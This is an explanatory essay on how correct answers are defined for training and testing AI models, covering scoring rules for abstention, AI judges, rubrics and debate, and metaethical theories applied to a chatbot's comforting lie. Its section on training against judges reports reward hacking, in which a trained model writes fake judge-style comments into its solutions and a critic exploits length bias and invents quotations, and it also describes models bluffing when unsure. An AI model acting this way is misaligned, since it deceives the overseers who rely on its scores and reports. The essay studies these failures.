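They advise documenting the choices and, where possible, building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. In one case they cite, undocumented processing had made a set of MRI scans artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance dropped by 47% when researchers tried it on newly collected scans. Asking whether people agreed with the original dataset could not have revealed this problem.

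### Forecasts

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when the model responds, so there is no answer key to leak or memorise. For example, Saturday's weather determines whether a forecast of rain in Glasgow was right, but somebody first has to choose the rain gauge, the hours and the smallest amount that counts as rain. If they forget to set a minimum and 0.1 mm falls, people will have to decide whether that counts.

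A forecast can also express how sure the forecaster is. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) and squares it. Lower scores are better. If you think there's a 70% chance of rain and say so, your expected score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Saying 100% would give you an expected score of 0.30, and saying 50% would give you 0.25. You do best by reporting what you really think.

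One dry Saturday doesn't show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong. You would need many such forecasts to see whether it rained on about 70% of the days. You also have to wait for the outcome, so a developer who wants to train a model this month can't use a question about 2030. Most of what people ask a chatbot doesn't call for a forecast.

### Should a model guess when it isn't sure?

Even an error-free answer key doesn't determine how many points "I don't know" should get. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

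A model can't avoid this problem by learning every fact. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The model can't work out a birthday from other facts. They think later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this.

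Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has 70% confidence in an answer, guessing earns 0.7 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model should therefore guess, even if its confidence is only 1%.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs three points. Guessing earns

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

points on average, so the model does better to abstain. Neither the answer key nor the model's knowledge has changed.

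More generally, if a model has a probability p of being right and a mistake costs c points, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the penalty therefore has to be

c = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only if more than this sure | Penalty for a mistake | Average score for a guess at 70% | Best choice at 70% |
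|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.7 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which must be a slip. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds, and a model that was 70% sure should then guess.)

The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models scores higher. For example, two models might each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, although the second gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the second model's score falls to −20, while the first model's stays at 60.

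Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, including SWE-bench, score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Models taking FrontierMath are told that a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up with models that bluff because they want high scores on these tests. Such scoring clearly favors guessing over not answering, but how much bluffing it explains is less certain. That depends on how closely developers train their models to do well on such tests, and the paper doesn't include a training experiment.

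*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to the automatically checked rewards used to train models. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Raising the reward makes a model abstain more often, so the developer has to decide how many correct answers to give up for fewer wrong ones.

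Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake would cause, but this varies too much between uses and users to be practical. A wrong guess matters less in a pub quiz than in a question about a medicine's dose. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary confidence threshold for answering as long as the instructions state it, so that every model is given the rules and one model can do well at every threshold. This also requires the model's confidence estimates to be reliable, and GPT-4's became less reliable after training on human feedback.

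Besides saying "I don't know", asking for clarification is another useful alternative to guessing. A programmer who got one of SWE-bench's vague descriptions at work could ask the person who wrote it what they wanted. A model that stopped to ask during the test would fail the task, while one that guessed the function's name correctly could pass.

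## What changes when AI models do the reviewing?

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key, and having paid reviewers compare the chatbot's answers is slow. Developers can use an AI model to compare them instead. People write down what makes an answer good, the model applies those criteria, and developers use its judgments to train another model. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

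### From comparisons to written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. The researchers started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it would help a user hack into a neighbour's wifi. They had it criticise its own answer against a written principle and then rewrite it. In their example, the new answer warns that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers.

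After that, an AI judge took over the comparisons. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and the judge compared them using one of 16 principles picked at random. Under one principle, the judge had to decide which answer was less harmful and choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The label was the judge's probability for each answer, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

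The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied 135,296 for helpfulness, and crowdworkers scored the finished chatbots. They rated the new chatbot more harmless than an older one trained on human labels about harm, but the scoring instructions favoured the new one. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer a refusal with an explanation to an evasive one, while the people whose labels trained the older chatbot never got that instruction and often rewarded evasion. Part of the gain may therefore come from a new definition of a good refusal.

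Written principles are easier to inspect than labels, because anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what policy they imply. Developers can also change the policy by writing a new sentence instead of collecting new labels. For example, Bai and colleagues found that with too much training, their chatbot became harsh, or told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help.

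### Who interprets the rules?

The sixteen principles used words like "wise" and "ethical", which leave a lot open to interpretation, so the judge's 182,831 verdicts also depended on its training. In one version of the experiment, the judge had only been pre-trained, so its picture of a wise and polite person came mostly from the text it had learned to predict. In another, the judge was a model that had learned from crowdworkers' helpfulness labels, and it reasoned step by step before choosing. The standard for harm now came from the researchers who wrote the principles, and partly from internet text, instead of from crowdworkers.

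The developer also decides how much to trust the judge. The judge that reasoned step by step nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100%. Bai and colleagues forced its probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%, because otherwise the chatbot learned to give extreme answers. The reward model's formula turns a 99% label into a target gap of 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, and a 60% label into a gap of only 0.4. They chose the range because it gave better results, and it didn't reflect how often the judge was right.

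Developers now write much longer documents. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a constitution that explains its reasons, and called it the "final authority" on how its model Claude should behave. Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions, including rankings of possible answers. Explanations should help with cases nobody foresaw, but they leave more to the judge's interpretation than a rule against writing "log in" does. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI gives each rule and instruction a level of authority, so that a safety rule overrides a user's request.

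Many developers also use a *rubric*, a scoring guide that splits a good answer into separate criteria. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) sets out one way to do the arithmetic. The judge gives each criterion k a mark a(k) of 1 or 0, each criterion has a weight w(k), and

score = Σ w(k) × a(k) / Σ w(k)

For example, a rubric for medical answers might give a weight of 3 to the right dose and 1 each to mentioning side effects and using plain language. An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets the other two criteria scores 2/5, or 0.4. With equal weights, the same marks from the judge would give it 0.67.

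Models increasingly write the rubrics too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into scoring items. They left out deliberate underperformance because detecting it from a single answer requires knowing what the model can do. Breaking a rule therefore won't affect this kind of score if no single answer can reveal the violation.

A bad rubric does the same damage as a bad answer key. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a medical question that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One answer treated the missing evidence as proof that a treatment had zero chance of preventing infection. An AI judge using a model-written rubric gave that answer 100 out of 100 and an honest answer 36.

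OpenAI checks its rubrics by having people label whether sample answers follow the Model Spec, then comparing those labels with the rubric's results. When they differ, staff work out whether the rubric, the AI judge's reading of it or the human label is wrong. This is better than assuming the person is always right, but, as with the faulty dosage chart, it won't catch a mistake that the person and the judge both make.

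### Do several AI judges correct each other?

A developer who distrusts a single AI judge can have several vote. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models answer questions about pictures, then grade one another's answers and their own. Two people independently graded 400 of the conversations without seeing the models' votes, and settled their few disagreements by discussion. The models' majority vote matched the human verdict on 96.0% of those conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

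The eleven were unanimous on only 111 of the 400 conversations (27.8%), and they were wrong about one of those. The majority was wrong about 15 of the other 289. So a split vote was a useful warning, though the majority was still usually right.

The judges' job was easier than it looks from the numbers, because they and the human graders all had the reference answer, such as "a red bottle with a black cap", and only had to decide whether the model's final answer meant the same thing. If the reference answer had been wrong, the judges and the human graders would probably have made the same mistake, which would not have lowered the 96% figure.

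Every judge favoured its own answers, even after Teja and colleagues adjusted for answer quality and judge leniency. The average advantage was 2.6 percentage points, and the smallest model favoured itself by 12.9 points. The strictest judge accepted about 40% of answers and the most lenient accepted 72%. Voting limits the effect of self-preference fairly well, since each model casts only one of the eleven votes on its own answers.

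Majority voting is less effective against mistakes that the judges share. If eleven judges were each right on 89% of the conversations and their errors were independent, their majority would be wrong about once in 2,000 conversations. The actual majority was wrong once in 25, so unless many of the human verdicts were mistaken, the judges' errors were far from independent. One likely reason is that eight of the eleven judges are Alibaba's Qwen models, enough to outvote the other three.

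### Which step went wrong?

Judging an argument is harder than matching an answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three AI models had written to 79 difficult physics questions. They wanted to know whether each final answer was correct and which step, if any, was the first to contain an error.

Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its verdicts, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading the arguments and GPT-5.5's own annotations. The lead author then combined the two sets of annotations and settled disagreements without knowing whether each label came from the physicists or the AI models, though he also consulted other AI models.

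| Question | How often the physicists and the AI debate agreed |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 95.6% |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? (when both named one) | 51.4% |

Chance alone would produce about 15% agreement on the step. The low figure doesn't necessarily reflect a weakness in the AI models, because in a small pilot the human annotators agreed with each other on the exact step only 43% of the time. They disagreed most about how to treat approaches abandoned partway through a solution. The researchers decided that trying an approach that fails isn't an error, but making a false claim along the way is. That rule determines which step counts as the first error, but whether an equation is true doesn't depend on it.

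In 24 solutions, the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. The lead author decided the label for 16 of them. The standard for the hardest cases therefore rests largely on one person's judgement, although another physicist could check those decisions by working through the solutions.

Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight other models to look for errors in the solutions. When given the correct final answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with a wrong answer, but no more of the 24 that had a right answer and faulty reasoning.

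Next, the researchers gave seven of these judges a false answer key that matched a solution's wrong answer. The judges flagged errors 66 points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact faulty step without a key. With the false key, judges passed the solution in 98 of those cases. When a false key contradicted a correct solution, judges flagged errors 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a correct step in the middle of the reasoning.

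More capable judges were also affected. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when it had no answer key and 19% when it was given the false one. The researchers acknowledge that it is reasonable to rely on a key that the prompt describes as correct, but real keys are often wrong. Of the 99 questions they examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

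### Are human checkers any harder to sway?

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion you see. It may explain why the physicians approved faulty draft messages to patients and why the mammogram readers followed an AI system's wrong recommendations. A person who gives final approval to an AI judge's verdicts could be anchored too. The approval would then mostly repeat the judge's decisions while looking like independent human review.

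Neither of the last two studies measured anchoring in people, but both took precautions against it. Teja and colleagues took the stronger one by hiding the judges' votes. Yeadon and colleagues hid only who had proposed each label. This prevents the final reviewer from deferring to physicists or AI models as such, but the reviewer still starts from a suggested label.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers who judged tasks before reading the AI analysis found about a quarter more broken ones than the researcher who decided after AI agents had investigated. This hints that anchoring on a model's analysis can lead reviewers to miss errors, though the people and procedures also differed, so anchoring may not be the reason. Still, it takes little effort to have people record their own verdict before they see the AI judge's.

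### What happens when a model trains against its judge?

A judge that makes only a few mistakes can still be a poor source of rewards, because training finds the answers that it wrongly accepts and makes them more common. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Good written rules don't necessarily prevent it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges with rubrics still learned to exploit them. They scored well with the judge used in training but not with a stronger one. (The stronger judge was also an AI model, so strictly the result shows that the two judges came apart.)

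In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a critic could help. They trained a model on maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The problems had an answer key, but for this training the researchers used it only to measure accuracy.

Without a critic, accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. Nearly all its solutions contained such comments by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

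In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads each solution and writes an argument that it is wrong. The judge then votes eight times. For example, if six votes accept the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of a gap of less than five points.

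The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop. The judge's verdicts also helped train a model that was better at the task than the judge, which could solve only about 67% of the problems itself.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The critic invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and others in which accuracy improved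 but the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse.

### When should anyone trust an AI judge?

The case for AI judges is strongest on questions whose answers can be checked against something external, because a judge can check every answer. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken links, and a judge with a web browser could open every link. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) argues that judges often fail to verify even mechanical requirements when they only read an answer, and proposes a small judge that uses tools. People can use tools too, but they rarely have time to check every detail of thousands of answers, so AI judges could plausibly beat ordinary reviewers on these questions. None of the three experiments above tested this by giving AI judges and human reviewers the same items and scoring both against an external standard.

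Without an external check, developers usually measure how often the AI judge agrees with human reviewers. This measure can't show that the judge is better than the reviewers, because its score drops whenever it is right and they are wrong.

A developer can run some tests of an AI judge without knowing the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues changed only the answer key, so a large change in the verdict on the same solution showed that the judge was relying on the key. A developer can also change only an answer's length or tone, or argue with the judge, as Wu did, and see whether the verdict changes. These tests can reveal a judge that doesn't reliably track the quality of the answer, but they can miss one that is consistently wrong.

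A developer can also plant mistakes in good answers and count how many the judge finds, though these may not resemble the mistakes models make. It helps to have experts spend time investigating a random sample of answers, including ones the judge was sure about. A judge's good record on maths is weaker evidence that it can assess, say, political advice, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but bad arguments to be harder to recognise.

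When an AI model judges whether an answer follows a company's own rules, it stands in for the people who wrote them, and the developer can ask those people what they meant. But if a verdict is supposed to count because a particular group gave it, the group's members still haven't voted, even if the model predicts their vote perfectly. They could write the principles themselves, but a model would still determine how those principles apply to each answer.

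## Can a moral judgement be an error in the same sense?

A woman tells a chatbot that her dog died overnight and asks whether it would have lived if she had called the vet a day earlier. From the symptoms she describes, it probably would have. The chatbot replies that there was nothing she could have done. Of a hundred reviewers who read the exchange, 80 say the chatbot was wrong to tell this comforting lie.

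The reply is also false, and a vet could establish that even if all 100 reviewers believed it. It is much less clear what could show that the 80 are mistaken in judging the lie wrong. Developers face the same difficulty with many labels, because "harmful", "unfair" and "inappropriate" usually combine a factual claim with a moral judgement. *Metaethics* is the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true, and its main theories differ on what the 80 verdicts show.

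### Facts and ideal judges

*Moral realists* think that some acts are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A character in *An Ethical Dialogue* compares an act's wrongness to a notice hanging on it that we didn't put there. On this view, the 80 verdicts are fallible evidence about whether the lie was wrong, and they are mistaken if it was permissible.

The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the reviewers are, as in Condorcet's theorem. If they judge independently and each is right about such cases 60% of the time, an 80–20 split is about 37 billion times more likely if the lie was wrong than if it wasn't. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same split is equally strong evidence that the lie was permissible. A developer can measure how accurate reviewers are about dates by testing them on dates it already knows. To do the same for comforting lies, it would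 need a set of known moral truths about hard cases, and nobody has one that everyone accepts.

Some realists think observation could show that a moral judgement is mistaken. If goodness were just a matter of creating happiness, researchers could compare the happiness of bereaved pet owners who were told the truth with that of owners who were lied to. But people would still disagree about whether goodness is just a matter of creating happiness.

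*Ideal-observer theories* replace the independent fact with the reactions of an imaginary judge. The American philosopher Roderick Firth (1952) gave this judge complete and vivid knowledge of the non-moral facts and no personal stake. He admitted that any plausible description of the judge would partly describe God. The definition leaves out moral knowledge, because including it would make the theory circular.

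In terms of Wright's test, the ideal judge's reaction determines what is wrong, but the hired reviewers' reactions don't. Ben-Moshe points out in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that people who fall short of the ideal conditions can be wrong, individually or as a whole community. The 80 verdicts are therefore evidence of what a better-placed judge would say. The reviewers might be mistaken because they didn't know something about the woman, or because they have never lost a pet and couldn't imagine how the truth would feel.

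David Lewis's 1989 essay *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) requires less than a God-like judge. It holds that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. The main condition is that we can fully imagine what the thing would be like. On this view, our current opinions about value can be false. But Lewis also has to explain who "we" are, and *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) raises the problem that people's responses may not converge. If 60 of the reviewers would still condemn the lie after learning and imagining everything relevant, and 40 would accept it, there may be no single answer for all of them.

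### Procedures and group standards

*Constructivists* hold that a moral claim is correct if a suitable procedure supports it, so the 80 verdicts are only an input. The American political philosopher John Rawls called his procedure *reflective equilibrium*. People adjust their principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together. Suppose the same 80 reviewers approve of a nurse falsely telling a family that their father died without pain. They would have to find a relevant difference between the two lies or give up one of their verdicts.

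T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would allow an act. Take a principle that lets chatbots lie whenever the truth would hurt. Another owner, whose dog really was beyond saving, could object that the chatbot would tell her the same thing either way, so she would have no reason to believe it. This seems a good objection, and it would be just as good if one reviewer raised it against the other 99. (Habermas, by contrast, wants the people concerned to hold the discussion themselves.)

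For *relativists*, a moral judgement is true or false only relative to some group's standards. Gilbert Harman, who defended this view in 1975, traced those standards to an implicit agreement among the group's members. On this view, the 80 verdicts reflect one group's standards for comforting lies. They can be mistaken if the reviewers misapply their own standards, or if another group's standards apply. Ben-Moshe quotes the 18th-century philosopher Adam Smith, who thought that a degree of politeness admired in Russia would seem "rudeness and barbarism" at the French court. If the 20 dissenters come from a community that expects kind lies in times of grief, they needn't be mistaken either.

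### Attitudes and error theory

*Expressivists* think that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts. For Blackburn, calling the lie wrong expresses disapproval of it, and for the American philosopher Allan Gibbard, it expresses acceptance of norms against it. Wright (1995) explains in *Truth in Ethics* that expressivists accuse both realists and their sceptical opponents of mistaking moral language for descriptions of fact.

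Part of the appeal of expressivism is that moral judgements seem to move people to act. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith sets out three claims that are hard to combine: moral judgements express beliefs, they are necessarily connected with motivation, and motivation requires desires, which are distinct from beliefs. Expressivists deny that moral judgements express beliefs, at least of the ordinary descriptive kind.

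On this view, the 80 verdicts show that 80 people disapprove. Others can still criticise their disapproval for resting on a false belief about what the woman wanted, or for clashing with their approval of the nurse.

Blackburn also wants to keep the things people ordinarily say about moral truth, a project he calls *quasi-realism*. In the interview *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*, Blackburn (2002) says that moralising is basically a way of expressing attitudes, but "we talk as if there were a truth in that talk". According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, one claim Blackburn wants to keep is that whether something is wrong doesn't depend on our attitudes. Ridge (2015) explains in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that quasi-realists treat this claim as itself a moral judgement. Someone can disapprove of cruelty even in an imaginary world where everybody approves of it.

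The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued for an *error theory* in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that people who make moral judgements are claiming to state objective facts, but that there are no such facts. They would have to be unlike anything else in the world, because they would give people reasons to act whatever those people wanted. If Mackie is right, all 80 verdicts are false, however carefully the reviewers reached them. That doesn't make the 20 dissenters right, because "the lie was morally permissible" may also be a claim about a moral fact.

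Error theorists have to decide what to do with moral talk. *Ethics Without Errors* argues that some of their proposals may be inconsistent with their reasons for accepting the theory. It also objects to error theory based on what people would lose if they gave up moral talk.

### Can expressivists admit that their deepest views might be wrong?

Suppose that one of the 80 reviewers, Ana, says, "I believe the lie was wrong, but I might be mistaken." A realist can explain this easily, because on that view there is a fact about whether the lie was wrong, and Ana may have missed it. Blackburn instead explains her doubt through the qualities Ana admires in a judge, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. Ana knows that other people form bad opinions when they lack these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt herself. On this account, she worries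 that she would drop her view if she improved in these ways.

In 2007, Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued that this explanation fails for a person's most secure views. Ridge quotes his definition of a *stable* belief as one that the believer wouldn't abandon after any change they would endorse as an improvement. Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

1. On Blackburn's account, Ana's view is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to drop it.
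2. If her view is stable, no improvement would lead her to drop it.
3. So Ana can't coherently think that her view is both stable and mistaken.
4. But she can think this about Ben, who accepts the lie, because she doesn't have to share his idea of an improvement.

If quasi-realism were correct, Ana could therefore rule out that she is fundamentally wrong, but not that Ben is. Ben could use the same argument about himself, but they can't both be right about the lie.

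Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan confuses a change that is an improvement with one that the believer would regard as an improvement. A stable belief survives every change the believer would regard as an improvement, but it might not survive every change that is one. Suppose Ana thinks that talking to bereaved people only clouds a reviewer's judgement, and would still think so afterwards. She wouldn't count being persuaded by them as an improvement, but it might be one, so her view could be both stable and mistaken.

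Critics can ask whether Ana can apply this distinction to herself, since she regards whatever she judges to be an improvement as one. Ridge thinks that assuming she can't would beg the question. But he finds Blackburn's reply incomplete, because Blackburn doesn't specify exactly what state of mind a speaker expresses by saying "I might be mistaken" when she also thinks her view is stable. Ridge's solution depends on the difference between saying that no improvement *would* change her mind and saying that none *could*.

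The disagreement is about what moral error is. If a moral error is only what the believer would correct by her own standards of improvement, a perfectly stable view can't contain one. Blackburn needs a broader idea of improvement, which he has to explain in terms of attitudes.

A company can make its policy on comforting lies stable by listening only to critics who share its views. Most people would say the policy could still be wrong, which supports Blackburn's distinction. Realists can explain more simply how it could be wrong, but they have to defend the claim that moral facts exist.

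### Does slavery prove that there are moral facts?

Slavery is the usual counterexample to deciding moral truth by vote. Many societies accepted it for centuries, and they were wrong, so acceptance alone doesn't make a practice right. Some moral realists conclude that those societies missed a moral fact.

The example of slavery does not establish that conclusion by itself. The supposed consensus usually left out the people who were enslaved. Defenders of slavery also made false claims about enslaved people's abilities and happiness, which better information would have corrected. Constructivists can add that an enslaved person could reasonably reject any principle that allowed slavery. Expressivists can condemn slavery even in societies that approved of it.

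Ben-Moshe bases another explanation on Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator. A judge who fairly applies a slaveholding society's standards might consider the interests of "all concerned" but take that to mean only other slaveholders. A universal impartial spectator doesn't represent any particular society, so it has no reason to leave out the enslaved. People can construct this standard from their own experience of judging others and being judged, even if nobody in their society has yet applied it.

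The hardest case is a slaveholder who knows all the facts, vividly imagines what slavery is like, and still approves of it. A realist can say he is mistaken. Firth can exclude him as an ideal observer because he has a personal stake, but a critic may ask why impartiality belongs among the ideal conditions unless we already value fairness. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had had different dispositions. A relativist may have to say that the slaveholder breaks no standard he accepts. Mackie can't say that slavery is truly wrong, though he can say its defenders got many facts wrong.

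The example of slavery therefore refutes the idea that majority approval makes something right, but it doesn't by itself show that there are moral facts. It supports realism more directly for people who are sure that slavery would be wrong even if every informed and impartial judge approved of it. In the case of the lie, a developer should at least ask whether any of the 100 reviewers had recently lost a pet.

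### Should anyone defer to a moral expert?

When reviewers disagree about the dose of a medicine, a developer can ask a pharmacist. It might similarly ask a moral philosopher about the lie. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that philosophers have some advantages, including practice in reasoning and time to think about moral questions. But in a 2012 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order in which people saw moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts at least as much as other people's.

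Moral experts are also hard to identify. Anyone can check a pharmacist's advice against what happens to patients, but we can usually check a philosopher's moral verdicts only against other moral verdicts.

Some useful expertise concerns ordinary facts. A grief counsellor may know how people react when they learn that someone lied to comfort them. Reviewers can defer to her about that under any of these theories, since it is no different from deferring to the pharmacist.

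Deferring on the moral question itself is more controversial. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009) imagines Eleanor, who asks a reliable friend whether eating meat is wrong and accepts the answer without thinking about it further. Hills allows that Eleanor might gain moral knowledge this way, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, because she can't explain why eating meat is wrong or work out what to say about a slightly different case. One can reply that Eleanor may still act better by trusting her friend than by relying on her own worse judgement.

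A chatbot that gives moral verdicts without reasons puts its users in Eleanor's position. If reviewers explained why they objected to the lie, users could evaluate those reasons for themselves.

### What did Delphi learn from the crowd?

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that gave short verdicts on moral questions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements from existing crowdsourced datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Some of the situations being judged came from the "Dear Abby" advice column and a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?". Delphi's verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's OK" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

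The 2022 revision of the paper reports that Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. "Correct" here means the output matched the crowd's label. If the test had included the comforting lie with a majority-vote label, Delphi would have been marked correct for agreeing with the 80, even if they were mistaken. Part of the data came from a benchmark that deliberately avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing, so success on those items is weak evidence of success on hard cases.

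*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that the project rests on a category error. It compares the project with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. The ox had a single weight that anyone could verify, but the paper argues that moral questions have no such answers. The average moral opinion often just reflects the majority view, and the paper points out that discrimination against Roma people has majority support in parts of Europe.

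A realist could accept this warning about majorities and still reject the charge of a category error. On a realist view, the lie has a moral status just as the ox has a weight, but we have no instrument to measure it. Talat and colleagues call anti-Roma discrimination unethical even where most people support it, so they think a majority can get ethics wrong. They argue that societies develop their ethics through debate and dissent, which a model like Delphi can't provide. This is a good reason not to treat an average as final, but a society can also reach a bad conclusion through debate.

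Talat and colleagues also question the claim that Delphi merely describes people's moral views. Predicting that 80 of 100 reviewers would condemn the lie is a description, but answering "it's wrong" when somebody asks about the lie is a moral judgement that leaves out the disagreement. They add that some of Delphi's verdicts aren't about morality. Its output for drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is health advice.

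In the 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues maintain that their goal is "strictly" descriptive and that they don't endorse particular judgements in the data. They base their method on a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for common patterns in many people's moral judgements. They argue that this is useful even if there are no moral truths, because it can still show what many people believe. If there are moral truths, refining common sense might lead to them, as science grew out of ordinary perception. They also accept that crowds share prejudices, and say that a model would ideally need general principles of justice as well.

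This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't make Delphi's verdicts reliable moral advice. Common sense would have to be refined, as they mention, to reach moral truth, but the dataset kept the crowdworkers' judgements as they were. Rawls's procedure called for competent judges and carefully considered judgements.

Even if Delphi's answers are taken only as descriptions of people's moral views, it should be clear whose views they describe. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that for some of the source datasets, little is known about the annotators except that they worked on Mechanical Turk. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children "okay" and spending $15 billion "wasteful". Few of the annotators are likely to have thought $15 million was a reasonable amount.

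### What can a developer claim?

Suppose the developer marks the chatbot's lie as a moral error after seeing the 80 verdicts. The meaning of that label depends on which theory the developer accepts.

| Theory | What the developer can claim | A good reason to withdraw the label |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The lie was wrong, and the verdicts are evidence of this | The reviewers are unreliable about this kind of lie |
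| Ideal-observer and response-dependent theories | Suitably informed judges would condemn the lie | Reviewers accept the lie once they know and imagine more |
| Constructivism | A justified procedure rules out the lie | A principle that allows the lie survives the procedure |
| Relativism | The lie breaks a particular group's standards | The reviewers misread those standards |
| Expressivism | The lie was wrong, which expresses the developer's own disapproval | The disapproval rests on ignorance or conflicts with the developer's other attitudes |
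| Error theory | The lie breaks a rule that the developer has adopted | The rule doesn't cover this case |

An expressivist developer can't treat the label as merely a report of the reviewers' attitudes, because calling the lie wrong means taking a moral position, which the developer then has to defend. An error theorist can still call a breach of company rules an "error", but shouldn't present those rules as moral truths.

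Under any of these theories, the developer can say that the reply was false, that 80 of 100 reviewers objected to it, and that it broke the company's honesty rule, if there is one. Whether users have any reason to accept the company's authority to make that rule is a separate question of legitimacy. The developer needs more than the vote to say that the lie was morally wrong, although under relativism a representative vote could nearly settle the matter for the group it represents.

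## Who has the right to settle a disputed verdict?

The person most likely to answer a question correctly isn't always the one with the right to settle it. A vet can tell a company whether a dog could have been saved, but that expertise doesn't give the vet the right to decide what the company's chatbot tells bereaved owners.

Suppose someone has heard that fluoride lowers children's IQ and asks a chatbot whether their town should stop adding it to the water. The chatbot replies, "The amount in your water doesn't lower IQ, so the town should keep adding it." A reviewer marks this correct, and a user objects.

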